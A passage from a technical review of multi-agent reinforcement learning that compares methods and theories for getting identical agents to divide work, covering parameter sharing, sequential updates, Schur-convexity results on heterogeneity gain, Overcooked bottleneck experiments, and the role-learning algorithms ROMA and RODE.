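Christianos and colleagues proposed a compromise in which only similar agents share a network. Before the main training, the agents act at random and record what happens. A small encoder network turns each agent's index number, its only input, into a short code. A second network uses the code and the agent's current observation and action to predict the agent's next observation and reward. Agents that experience the world in the same way end up with similar codes, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the agents into groups with one network each.

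The groups matched the true agent types in every environment and training run, so a designer who knew the types would probably have chosen the same groups. In the warehouse game with 16 robots, selective sharing scored 32.27, compared with 21.30 for a shared network with labels and 0.33 for separate networks. In the colour game with 30 agents, selective sharing took a little over half as long to train as separate networks.

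This works because the agents in those tasks differ from the start, by their colours or their unit types. It offers little help to identical cooks who need to take on different roles. Their codes would be the same, so the algorithm would put them in one group and they would again share one policy. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the grouping with trained policies, but they did not test the idea. If the agents have not begun to differ by then, the second grouping would also put them together.

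### Updating one agent at a time

When agents have separate networks, updates that would each help on their own can make the team worse when combined. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if they differ and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent currently chooses 0 80% of the time. An agent then expects 0.4 from choosing 0 and 1.4 from choosing 1, so it switches to 1. If both agents update at once, both switch and the reward drops to −1, the worst outcome in the game.

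Updating the agents in turn solves this, with each agent taking earlier updates into account. The first agent switches to 1. The second compares a reward of 2 for choosing 0 with −1 for choosing 1, and settles on 0. The order of updates has created a division of work between agents that started out the same.

The method rests on a result about the advantage $A(s, \mathbf{a})$, which measures how much better the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is than the team's average behaviour in state $s$. Zhong and colleagues split it into one term per agent:

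$$A(s, a^1, \dots, a^n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(s, a^1, \dots, a^{m-1}, a^m)$$

Each term is what agent $m$'s action adds, given the actions of the agents before it. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive term, the total is positive. They use this to prove that the exact form of their algorithm never lowers the team's expected reward. With a random order in each round, it also tends towards a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can raise the reward by changing its policy alone.

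A team can be at a Nash equilibrium without dividing the work at all. In the game with two halves, suppose all four agents choose 0. They earn nothing, and if one of them switches to 1, they still earn nothing, because two agents have to switch. The team is at a Nash equilibrium with zero reward, and the guarantee does not ensure that it will leave.

In practice, the method has done well on robots with many different parts. Zhong and colleagues tested HAPPO, a practical version of it, on a simulated humanoid whose parts are controlled by 17 agents. HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO with one shared network learned nothing useful. The two methods differ in both how they share weights and how they update them, so this result alone does not show which difference mattered. However, HAPPO did worse on a simpler walking robot when its agents shared weights, and Tessera and colleagues' hypernetwork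 did as well as sequential updates on the 17-agent humanoid without updating agents in turn. On the humanoid, at least, different weights seem to matter more than the order of updates.

Separate networks can hurt performance when agents are similar. On the SMACv2 map with 10 units against 11, HAPPO, which uses separate networks, won 16.2% of battles, while MAPPO with a shared network won 29.7%.

Updating agents in turn adds little computing time. In two runs of 10 million steps, HAPPO took about 8% longer than MAPPO. Noise is a more serious problem. The training data come from the old policies, so before an agent can learn from them, the algorithm has to reweight each sample by how much more or less likely the new policies of the agents already updated make the recorded actions. The weight is the product of one ratio for each of those agents. If 16 agents have each made their recorded action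 50% more likely, the sample counts $1.5^{16}$ times, or about 657 times, as much.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, prove that in the worst case the noise grows exponentially with the number of agents already updated. On the 17-agent humanoid, they measured variances as high as a million. They limit the reweighting by clipping, and the clipped versions did better than the methods they were compared with in most of the test environments. HAPPO's random update order spreads the noise over all the agents but does not reduce it.

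### Drawing lots

Identical agents can also take different jobs if they draw random numbers and announce them before acting. Suppose four agents each draw a whole number from 0 to 255. All four numbers differ in about 98% of draws, and the agents can then rank themselves by number and take the first, second, third and fourth job. If they chose among the four jobs at random without communicating, they would all pick different jobs 9.4% of the time.

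Patil and colleagues built this idea into a network. At every time step, each agent draws a random number that its teammates can see. It ignores all teammates with lower numbers than its own, so the agent with the highest number considers only the task, and the agent with the lowest takes account of all the others.

In a game where two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions, agents with a ranking network succeeded every time, while deterministic methods stayed near 50%. Ordinary random noise did not work as a substitute in a StarCraft-style test, where replacing the ranking with random dropout, which switches off parts of the network, reduced the win rate to zero.

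A team trained with four agents also coped with two to eight agents on simulated movement tasks, but agents that trained in pairs on a version with three actions failed when a third player joined.

Every agent must send a message at every step. The ranking also changes with every draw, so it determines who gives way to whom at that moment but does not by itself create a lasting role.

Another approach lets the agents act one after another, each seeing what the others have chosen. This takes as many rounds as there are agents, and Patil and colleagues point out that someone has to decide the order. For truly identical agents, agreeing on who goes first is the same problem as agreeing on who does which job. A designer can solve it by giving the agents index numbers, but those numbers already distinguish them.

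Breaking symmetry also creates arbitrary conventions. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that earn +1 for choosing the same side and −1 for choosing different sides. One pair may learn to go left and another to go right. Both pairs do perfectly, but an agent from one pair will fail when matched with an agent from the other. The same can happen in a kitchen if cook 1 learned to handle onions in one training run and bowls in another. Combining cook 1 from the first run with cook 2 from the second then gives two onion cooks.

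### Different networks and different behaviour

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) distinguish neural heterogeneity, where agents have different networks, from behavioural heterogeneity, where they behave differently. Either can occur without the other. They tested how the two are related in a game in which agents have to cover several goals. The team's reward depends on its least-covered goal, so the agents should spread out.

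When agents could not sense each other, those sharing one network all headed towards the middle, while those with separate networks split up and covered both goals. Amir and colleagues then gave the agents a sensor that detects teammates within a certain radius and widened the radius in steps from 0 to 0.35. The heterogeneity gain, here the separate-network team's reward minus the shared-network team's, shrank as the radius grew.

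Agents that share a network can act differently when they can see one another, because each has a different view. One agent sees its teammate on its left, for example, while the teammate sees that agent on its right. A single rule, such as "go to the goal that is farther from your teammate", then sends them to different places.

The experiment used only four training runs per setting, and Amir and colleagues present it as an illustration of an effect that others had already found. It still changes how to read comparisons between separate and shared networks. A shared network may do worse because its agents cannot tell themselves apart, which better sensors could fix without adding weights. Even when the gap is small, the agents may behave differently because they have divided the work using what they see.

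Training can also do the opposite and make agents with their own weights behave alike. Tessera and colleagues measured the distance between the identity codes that their hypernetwork learned for four agents, on a scale where 0 means that two codes point the same way and 1 means that they are unrelated. The codes started out unrelated. The average distance fell to 0.88 when all four agents had to reach the same goal, and stayed at about 1.01 when each had its own goal.

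Even an agent's starting position can identify it. When Christianos and colleagues applied their encoder to a StarCraft battle, it separated the unit types as intended, but it also separated units of the same type, apparently because they started in different places. A shared network can use the same information. Agents that begin in fixed, distinct positions may therefore divide the work without an index number or a message, and lose that division when the positions change.

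## When a team of specialists beats a team of generalists

Making identical agents act differently takes extra weights, inputs or messages, so it helps to know beforehand whether specialization will improve performance enough to justify them. Two theories are meant to predict this from the task alone. Amir and colleagues base their prediction on how the reward combines the agents' efforts, and Mieczkowski and colleagues base theirs on how many agents can work on the same step at once. Neither theory depends on where the roles come from, so the predictions apply to both assigned and emergent roles.

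### Effort, task scores and team reward

In Amir and colleagues' model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts a share $r_{ij}$ of its effort into task $j$, and its shares add up to at most 1. An inner function $T_j$ turns all the efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task, and an outer function $U$ turns the $M$ scores into the team's reward:

$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\big)$$

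Here $A$ is the table of all efforts and $a_j$ is its column for task $j$. The inner function treats the agents as interchangeable and the outer function does the same for the tasks. More effort never lowers a score, and a higher score never lowers the reward.

The choice of functions describes the kind of work. If the inner function is the maximum, only the largest effort counts, as when one agent is enough to find a lost object. If it is the minimum, the least committed agent sets the score, so the task needs every agent. If it is the mean, efforts add up. The outer function combines tasks in the same way. With the minimum, the reward depends on the worst-covered task, and with the maximum, one finished task is enough.

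The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents may differ, minus the best reward when all must act alike:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

Acting alike means that every agent has the same row in the table, for example 75% on task A and 25% on task B.

Suppose four agents have to search four rooms. One agent is enough for each room and every room counts equally, so the inner function is the maximum and the outer function is the mean. If the agents all act alike and each puts a share $c_j$ into room $j$, that room's score is $c_j$ and the reward is

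$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Agents that act alike earn a team score of 1/4 whether they all search the first of four rooms or each divide their effort equally among the rooms. If each agent takes a different room, every room scores 1 and so does the team, which gives a heterogeneity gain of 3/4. With $M$ tasks and at least $M$ agents, the gain is $(M-1)/M$, so acting alike loses a larger share of the possible reward as the number of tasks grows.

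### Uneven effort and Schur-convexity

The general version of this result depends on whether a task goes better when one agent does most of it or when the agents share it evenly. Majorisation is a way to compare how uneven two lists of numbers are. If two lists $x$ and $y$ have the same total, $x$ majorises $y$ when, for every $k$, the $k$ largest entries of $x$ add up to at least as much as the $k$ largest entries of $y$. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) majorises (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its largest entry is 1 rather than 0.5, its two largest add up to 1.5 rather than 1, and both lists total 1.5. If the entries are the agents' efforts, moving 0.5 from the busiest agent to the idlest turns the first list into the second.

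A function is Schur-convex if the more uneven of two lists never gives a lower value, and Schur-concave if it never gives a higher value. The maximum and the sum of squares are Schur-convex, while the minimum and the sum of square roots are Schur-concave. The plain sum is both, since it doesn't depend on how the agents split the work. A function is strictly Schur-convex if the more uneven list gives a higher value whenever the lists differ by more than their order.

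Amir and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives a condition for a gain from specialization when there are at least two agents and two tasks. Suppose every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward strictly rises whenever any task score rises. Then either specialization brings a gain ($\Delta R > 0$), or every best way for the agents to act alike puts all their effort into a single task.

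The proof redistributes effort among agents while keeping each task's total the same. If three agents each split their effort equally between two tasks, each task gets 0.5 from every agent and 1.5 in total. If agent 1 instead works only on task A, agent 2 only on task B, and agent 3 half on each, both tasks still get 1.5. But the three agents' efforts are now 1, 0 and 0.5 on task A and 0, 1 and 0.5 on task B, which is more uneven. A strictly Schur-convex score therefore rises for both tasks, and so does the reward. The same method works for any shared plan, unless all the agents already work full time on the same task.

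An example shows why the theorem needs its exception. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and each task's score is the sum of the squared efforts on it. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the agents earn $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ whether they both work on task A or take one task each, so specialising gains nothing. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, two agents who act alike earn $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ however they split their effort, while specialists earn $1 + 1 = 2$. The square root makes a second unit of effort on the same task worth less than the first, so the team earns a higher reward by covering both tasks.

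Amir and colleagues prove a version with no exception for this kind of reward. Specialists always gain if each task score is a sum of strictly convex functions of the efforts, the reward is a sum of strictly concave, increasing functions of the scores, zero effort gives a zero score, and a zero score gives zero reward. A designer can check these conditions with ordinary calculus, without majorisation.

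Theorem 3.2 covers the opposite case, in which every inner function is Schur-concave. Then $\Delta R = 0$, whatever the outer function. For any division of work, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on it keeps the task's total the same and splits it evenly, which never lowers a Schur-concave score. The agents then all act alike and receive at least as much reward as before.

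The plain sum satisfies this condition, so specialists gain nothing if only the total effort on each task matters. Amir and colleagues apply this to a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which commanders spread troops over several battlefields and win each one where they outnumber a fixed opponent. Two commanders who each send half a division do as well as one who sends a whole division. If troops under two commanders fought less well than the same number under one, the score would become strictly Schur-convex. Commanders would then do better by specialising, unless the best shared plan was to send everyone to one battlefield.

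In Theorem 3.3, task scores are never negative, a task without effort scores 0, and the scores always add up to the same total $C$. If the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, then $\Delta R = 0$, because the reward is highest when one task has the whole total, and the agents can achieve that by all working on the same task.

With three or more tasks, only scores proportional to the total effort satisfy the constant-total condition. Theorem 3.2 already covers those scores, so Theorem 3.3 adds something only when there are two tasks. Outside this case, the outer function still matters informally, because it determines whether putting everyone on one task is a good plan. If finishing one task is enough, the agents can all do the same one and gain nothing from splitting up.

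The maximum is Schur-convex but not strictly, since (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) have the same largest entry. Theorem 3.1 therefore does not cover the four rooms, and Amir and colleagues work out the cases with a minimum, mean or maximum one by one. They also study a softer version of the maximum, a weighted average in which larger efforts get more weight. A setting $t$ controls how much more: at 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the maximum. When there are as many agents as tasks and the outer function is the mean or favours the weaker tasks, the gain is at least

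$$\frac{e^t}{e^t + N - 1} - \frac{1}{N}$$

For four agents this comes to 0.23 at $t = 1$, 0.46 at $t = 2$ and 0.73 at $t = 5$, close to the 3/4 in the rooms example. Specialisation still helps when the reward only mildly favours a single worker, though the gain is smaller.

### When an agent can only be in one place

All three theorems assume that an agent can divide its effort as finely as it likes. Many agents can't, because they have bodies and can be in only one place at a time. For some rewards, this changes whether specialists have an advantage. If four tasks all have to be done and efforts add up, four agents with divisible effort can each spend a quarter of it on each task, and specialists gain nothing. If each agent has to choose one task, agents that act alike leave three tasks undone and earn 0, while agents that each choose a different task earn 1/4.

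Level-based foraging, a common test game, shows the same effect. Agents move around a grid collecting food, and each item needs a certain number of agents on its cell. The score depends only on that number, so by Theorem 3.2, specialization would bring no gain if agents could divide their effort. But an agent can stand on only one item at a time. With six agents and four items that each need two agents, a team that acts alike collects one item at a time, while a team split into three pairs collects three.

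Amir and colleagues give a formula for this case. It predicts no gain from specialisation when the team is too small to form a second group. For example, if a team has six agents and every item needs all six, they have to move together. Adding agents can therefore make specialisation useful in a task where it previously gave no benefit.

### Testing the theory with learning agents

The theorems compare the best possible teams, but in their experiments Amir and colleagues had to compare trained ones. They again subtracted the shared-network team's reward from the separate-network team's. Their first game lasts a single step and has no observations, so a shared network cannot tell its agents apart. They trained four agents to choose among four tasks, using 12 million steps and nine random seeds per setting. The table gives the predicted and learned gains for five of the nine combinations of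 functions.

| Outer and inner function | Divisible effort, predicted | Learned | One task each, predicted | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of tasks, best agent counts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of tasks, best agent counts | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of tasks, mean of agents | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best task counts, best agent counts | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Best task counts, weakest agent counts | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

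In the other four combinations, the theory predicts no gain, and the learned gains were within 0.01 of zero. The match was exact when each agent had to choose one task. When agents could divide their effort among tasks, the separate networks earned slightly less than the best possible reward.

The prediction clearly failed only with eight agents, eight tasks and a reward that requires everyone to choose the same task. The predicted gain was 0, but the team with separate networks scored 0.75 less than the team with a shared one. Eight separate learners need time to settle on the same task, while agents with one network agree from the start. Amir and colleagues report that more training brings the gap back to zero. The theory describes the best possible teams, so it leaves out this delay, which matters when training time is limited.

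They then tested tasks that unfold over time. In goal capture, the game from the experiment with widening sensors, an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the others. The gain was 0.21 when the reward depended on the worst-covered goal and one agent could cover it, and 0.12 when the reward averaged the goals. None of the other combinations gave a clear gain.

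The theory gives the same gain for both rewards, so it doesn't explain why the measured gain was 0.21 with the minimum and 0.12 with the average. When the reward depends on the worse-covered of two goals, steering to the midpoint between them is the only good plan for agents that act alike, and the shared network seldom found it. When the reward is the average, many plans are equally good, and the network found one more easily. Part of the 0.21 gain therefore comes from the shared network's failure to find its best plan. That gain would also have been smaller if the agents could have seen each other, as the sensor experiment showed.

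In a game of tag, two learning chasers pursued two scripted runners among obstacles. When the reward required both runners to be caught, chasers with separate networks split up and outscored chasers with a shared network, which concentrated on one runner, by 3.47. When the reward was averaged over the runners, the gain from separate networks was only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across the nine runs. Amir and colleagues count the averaged result as a confirmed prediction, but several runs must have shown little or no gain. With eight chasers and three runners, the gain for catching everyone was still positive, at 1.24, with a standard deviation of 0.62. When one catch was enough, the separate networks scored 3.71 lower than the shared one.

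The football test was the least favourable to the theory, because only part of the reward had the form that the theorems assume. Two learners started at midfield, with the ball and a scripted defender nearby. They earned a reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it, and Amir and colleagues added a second reward for attending to the ball and the defender. When one agent was enough for each job, the gain was 1.76 if the worse-covered job set the reward and 1.18 if the reward averaged the two. The gain was 0.01 when the inner and outer functions were both means, and −0.08 when both were minimums. Only the added reward changed between these comparisons, so football alone did not favour specialists.

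### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also built an algorithm, HetGPS, that searches for such rewards automatically. The designer leaves some of the environment's settings open, such as the value $t$ that moves a function between the mean and the maximum. The algorithm runs a team with separate networks and a team with a shared one in the same environment and measures the difference in their rewards. It then changes the settings to widen the difference, trains both teams further, and repeats.

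HetGPS finds that direction by tracing the effect of each setting through every step of a simulated episode. This requires a differentiable simulator, which lets a program calculate how a small change in any setting alters the result. The search added about 25% to the training time in the paper's experiments. HetGPS can also search in the opposite direction, for rewards where a shared network is good enough.

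In the goal capture experiments, HetGPS started with the mean as both the inner and the outer function. Across 13 seeds, it raised the inner setting and lowered the outer one until each goal's score depended on its most committed agent and the team's reward depended on the worst-covered goal. It reached the same result from the opposite extreme, with three seeds. A second family of functions, based on powers of the efforts, gave the same result.

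This helps confirm that the theory identifies the best reward in this game, since the algorithm uses none of the theorems. However, HetGPS measures the difference between two learned teams, so it could favour a reward just because a shared network learns badly under it. Amir and colleagues also concede that the search might oscillate in other environments.

### How many agents can do the same step

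The reward theory assumes that an agent can allocate its effort freely. In a kitchen with one pot, a second cook can't work at the pot while the first is using it, whatever the reward. Amir and colleagues list as an open question when an environment's dynamics, apart from its reward, favour specialists.

Mieczkowski and colleagues approach it through Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about computers with several processors. Suppose a share $f$ of a job can run $s$ times faster on parallel processors and the rest cannot speed up at all. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

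$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If half of the job cannot speed up, no number of processors can more than double the speed.

To adapt this to agents, they split a task into $m$ subtasks. Subtask $i$ takes a share $f(i)$ of the total time, and at most $k_i$ agents can work on it at once. Adding an $N$th agent speeds up the subtask by a factor of

$$s_i = \frac{\min(k_i, N)}{\min(k_i, N-1)}$$

The speed-up for the whole task is then

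$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(i)/s_i}$$

Task parallelisability is the speed-up from adding an agent that does the whole task alongside the others. With two agents, it ranges from 1, where the second agent adds nothing, to 2, where it doubles the output.

Take two agents and two subtasks of equal length, where only one agent at a time can do the first and any number can do the second. The factors are 1 and 2, so

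$$S = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/2} = \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 1.33$$

If each subtask takes a minute, one agent needs four minutes to make two items. Two generalists who start together have to take turns at the first subtask, which takes two minutes, and can then do the second at the same time, which takes one. They finish in three minutes, a speedup of 4/3, or about 1.33.

Mieczkowski and colleagues propose that agents should specialise when this number is low. In the example, one agent could do only the first step and pass each item to its partner. After the first minute, the pair would finish an item every minute, twice as fast as one agent working alone.

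Generalists can reach the same speed with good timing. If the second agent starts a minute after the first, it needs the restricted step just as the first leaves it, and neither waits again. The figure of 1.33 applies to a pair that completes each step before starting the next. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that their formula does not account for generalists who switch between jobs.

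The formula also doesn't estimate how fast specialists would be, so it doesn't give a value of $S$ below which a team should specialise. In the experiments, that threshold comes from a statistical model fitted to the results.

The formula needs a correction for larger teams because it overestimates the speed-up. In the same example, it gives a speed-up of 1.20 for a third agent, but the actual figure is about 1.13. Two agents need 1.5 minutes per item. Three agents finish three items in four minutes, three for the restricted step and one for the other, which is 1.33 minutes per item. The formula keeps using one worker's time shares, although the restricted step takes up a growing share of the time as the team grows.

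### The test in 3,200 kitchens

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in Overcooked. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reports on 3,200 kitchens that combined 14 floor plans, five recipes and varying numbers of pots, onion piles, bowls and other stations. In each kitchen they trained two agents, each with its own network, for 10 million steps. Both agents received the team's reward, and early in training each also earned small bonuses for useful steps such as adding a missing onion. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and kept the highest-scoring pair.

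To calculate a kitchen's parallelisability, the paper estimates each subtask's share of the time from the distance a cook has to walk, and counts the stations available for it. It also scores how crowded each route would be by counting the shortest paths between places in the kitchen that pass through the same spot, so a doorway on the way to the only pot scores high. The formula takes the smaller of this score and the number of stations as a subtask's capacity, although a high score means less room for a second cook. The paper does not fully explain how the score enters the formula.

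Most pairs specialised, with 74.9% scoring at least 0.5 on the Jensen-Shannon scale from 0 to 1 and 48.9% scoring above 0.9. Another 22.3% were almost pure generalists, scoring below 0.1.

As the theory predicts, pairs averaged higher with one pot (0.77) than with two (0.57), and higher in the most crowded floor plans (0.86) than in the least crowded (0.61). The total number of stations made no significant difference, so adding a second serving counter did not have the same effect as adding a second pot. This fits a theory of bottlenecks, in which extra stations help only where cooks would otherwise wait.

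Across the kitchens, the correlation between predicted parallelisability and specialisation was −0.486. This is negative, as expected, but leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The correlation ranged from −0.70 in an L-shaped kitchen to −0.24 in one with two islands, and in three of the 14 floor plans it could have arisen by chance.

A statistical model that used only a kitchen's parallelisability correctly classified 74.2% of cases as specialist or generalist, but a rule that always predicted specialists would have been right about equally often. The model found most of the generalist kitchens, which that rule would miss entirely, although more than half of the kitchens it labelled generalist had specialists in them.

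Pairs specialised more in larger kitchens, even after Mieczkowski and colleagues controlled for pots and crowding. To hold size constant, the researchers ran a second experiment in which every kitchen was a five-by-five grid. They varied the dividing walls, the number of pots and the number of onions in the recipe, and trained each pair with ten seeds.

The prediction's correlation strengthened to −0.667 and its accuracy rose to 90.9%, compared with about 58% for a constant guess. Pairs averaged 0.68 for specialisation with one pot and 0.28 with two. A long dividing wall produced the most specialised pairs, at 0.75, compared with 0.33 in an open room.

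However, the accuracy figure comes from few cases. After averaging over station positions, the experiment had 36 combinations of six floor plans, two pot counts and three recipes, and most were used to fit the model. The reported scores match what one mistake in a test set of eleven would give. The correlation is better evidence because it uses all 36 combinations.

In both experiments, trained pairs tend to specialise where the formula predicts that generalists would get in each other's way. This does not directly show that specialists score higher there, because the researchers did not run specialists and generalists in the same kitchen and compare their scores. Keeping the best of several training runs gives partial evidence, since it favours the higher-scoring strategy, but only among the strategies that the agents happened to learn.

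*Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) reports seven large experiments that tested the approach with pairs of humans and pairs of learning agents. The human pairs closely matched the predicted effects of bottlenecks, and the trained agents arrived at similar solutions, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a quirk of one training algorithm. Like the staggered generalists in the example with two subtasks, some trained pairs got around a bottleneck through precise timing that human pairs could not manage.

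### Learners that specialise too much

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran a third experiment to follow up the link between kitchen size and specialisation. They took kitchens where the best strategy was for both cooks to do everything, and added empty floor that left that strategy the best. The cooks could walk on the added floor in one condition but could not reach it in the other, where it only added to what the networks had to process. The experiment covered seven sizes, with ten seeds for each combination of size, condition and recipe.

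With three-onion soup and extra floor to explore, the average reward fell from 13.7 in the smallest kitchen to 6.7 in the largest. Specialisation rose from 0.31 to 0.75 over the same range, even though dividing the work was the wrong strategy in these kitchens.

With one-onion soup, by contrast, reward barely fell in the larger kitchens, from 24.8 to 24.3, even though the pairs became completely specialised. An unnecessary division of work can have little effect on reward when the recipe is short.

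Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialisation is a local optimum that agents can reach with less exploration. A cook who only carries onions has to learn one loop, rather than every route and station needed to make whole soups. Once one cook has learned that loop, its partner gains more by learning to plate and serve than by also carrying onions. Each then has little reason to learn the other's tasks, even if two all-round cooks would deliver more soup.

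The evidence that a larger state space (the number of situations the agents might face) generally increases specialisation is weaker than it appears in the paper's summary. According to the summary, agents became consistently more specialised even when the space they could explore stayed the same. In the detailed results for that condition, the correlation between kitchen size and specialisation was −0.04 for three-onion soup and −0.59 for one-onion soup, and neither was significant. The reward for three-onion soup did fall, from 13.7 to 6.5. Unreachable floor therefore made learning harder but did not reliably make the pairs more specialised. Some averages also rest on few runs, as only five of the ten three-onion runs in the largest of these kitchens produced enough behaviour to measure.

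The experiment still gives a good reason not to assume that an emergent role is useful. Agents may divide the work because the task rewards it or because the division was easier to learn, and the finished behaviour looks the same either way. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* likewise attributes some of the differences between human and machine pairs to biases in how the agents learn.

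It can also be a mistake to conclude that roles are useless because a team's agents all behave alike. Their shared network may have been unable to learn roles, as with the chasers who all ran after one target. If the task is simple enough, a designer can check whether roles would help by calculating the heterogeneity gain for the reward before training.

### What both theories leave out

Neither formula includes communication overhead. A specialist who passes half-finished work to a partner has to know when the partner is ready, and both theories assume that finding this out takes no effort. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect coordination overhead to interfere with their prediction as teams grow, and possibly to reverse it at some team sizes.

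Both theories also assume that agents are equally able. This is deliberate, to isolate the effect of the task, and if one robot can lift and another can only carry, the case for different jobs is usually obvious. But the predictions are of little use for teams whose members improve with practice. A cook that gets faster at chopping the more it chops has a reason to specialise that neither formula includes.

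The two theories also differ in what they count as specialisation. A positive heterogeneity gain means that agents should do different things at the same moment, but not that each should keep doing the same thing over time. Four agents who search four different rooms and swap rooms every minute earn the full reward if moving between rooms takes no time or effort. Over a long game they all do the same work, so Mieczkowski and colleagues' measure would count them as generalists. Agents need a further reason to keep lasting roles, such as the time it takes to walk between jobs or the effort of learning several.

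The parallelisability formula covers any number of agents, but the Overcooked experiments used only two. Amir and colleagues tested up to 11 agents in both the one-step game and tag. They warn that training may not achieve the predicted gain in much larger teams or harder tasks. In both sets of experiments, the agents learned any division of work through training.

Neither set included a team with assigned roles and the same training budget as the free learners. In the three-onion kitchens, one pair could have been trained with separate onion and bowl duties and another to make whole soups. Comparing their scores with the free learners' would show how much of the drop from 13.7 to 6.7 came from choosing the wrong division of work, and how much from cooks who had not learned their jobs well.

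## Algorithms that learn a role for each agent

A designer who doesn't know how to divide the work can still build a role variable into the learning algorithm. The variable is either a short list of numbers or a choice from a set of options, and training determines whether any agent becomes a scout or a decoy.

Most of these algorithms extend QMIX, in which each agent runs a network that scores every available action by how much it should help the team. A mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's future reward. Raising one agent's score never lowers that estimate, so each agent can pick its own highest-scoring action, and the mixing network is needed only during training. All agents in plain QMIX share one scoring network. The algorithms below make the scores depend on each agent's role.

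### ROMA: a role inferred from what an agent sees

ROMA samples a role from a distribution based on an agent's current observation and uses it to generate the weights of the agent's network. In the experiments the role was a list of three numbers. When Wang and colleagues tested these two steps without any further training objectives, the method did worse than QMIX on two of three StarCraft maps. A role that depends only on the current observation can change at every step, and nothing encourages agents with different jobs to take different roles. ROMA therefore adds two objectives.

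One objective makes roles identifiable, meaning that an agent's past behaviour should reveal its role. A separate network reads the agent's history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions and guesses its role distribution. The training then reduces the gap between the guess $q$ and the actual distribution $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i \mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i \mid \tau_i, o_i)\big)\right]$$

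Here $\rho_i$ is the role, $o_i$ the current observation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a marine's role switches between front line and rear at every step, the role is hard to predict from the marine's history, so this term favours roles that last.

The other objective makes roles specialised. Any two agents should either have similar roles or behave differently. ROMA gives each pair two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how well one agent's role fits the other's history, and the second, produced by a trained network, measures how dissimilar their histories are. The two scores should add up to at least 1, while a penalty keeps the dissimilarity scores low. If the objective only rewarded a good fit between roles and histories, every agent would end up with the same role. Without the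 penalty, the network could give every pair a high dissimilarity score.

On a mixed map with one medical unit, two heavy infantry and seven marines, the learned dissimilarity was about 0.96 between agents of different unit types and 0.08 between agents of the same type. The network learned to distinguish the unit types without explicit instruction to do so. This is a modest result, because the abilities of a unit that can heal but not attack already determine most of its role.

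ROMA adds both terms to QMIX's loss, weighting the identifiability term by 0.0001 and the specialisation term by 0.01. Wang and colleagues compared it with QMIX and four other algorithms on six standard StarCraft maps and three larger ones of their own, using five seeds each, and reported that it did substantially better than all five. ROMA also beat a QMIX network of about the same size, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. Removing the specialisation term hurt performance more than removing the identifiability term, and a version without either term never won a battle on the mixed map.

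The battle of 10 marines against 11 is more interesting because all the units are the same type, so type cannot distinguish their roles. At the start the roles depended on position, and the marines quickly formed an arc around the enemy. Seven steps later the roles depended on remaining health, with the healthiest marines moving forward to draw fire while the injured ones shot from behind. A marine keeps the forward role only while it stays healthy. The role describes the agent's current situation more than a lasting responsibility, and a designer could write much of it as one rule that all marines share.

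### RODE: a role as a set of actions

Tonghan Wang, ROMA's lead author, also led the work on RODE, which addresses a weakness of ROMA. Looking for good roles from scratch requires searching the same enormous space of joint behaviour as learning without roles, so RODE shrinks that space before it looks for roles.

For the first 50,000 steps, RODE collects experience and trains a network to predict an agent's next observation and the team's reward from the agent's current observation, its action and its teammates' actions. The network represents each action as a list of 20 numbers, and actions with similar effects end up with similar numbers. RODE then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the actions into groups, and each group becomes the action set of one role. Actions that fit no group are added to all of them.

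On a map called Corridor, six melee fighters face 24 weaker enemies. Each fighter has 30 actions, one for attacking each enemy and six others, such as moving. Wang and colleagues found three clear groups of actions, for attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. The six fighters have 729 million possible joint actions, but only 729 joint choices if each picks one of three roles.

Two levels of decisions follow. A role selector, shared by all agents, gives each agent a role and keeps it for several steps, usually five. It represents a role by the average of its actions' numbers, $z_{\rho_j}$, turns the agent's history into a list of the same length, $z_{\tau_i}$, and scores the match:

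$$Q_i(\tau_i, \rho_j) = z_{\tau_i} \cdot z_{\rho_j}$$

Until the next selection, the agent can take only the actions in its role's set, and the role's policy chooses among them. The selector learns from the team's reward through its own mixing network, because agents that choose roles independently might all pursue the same target.

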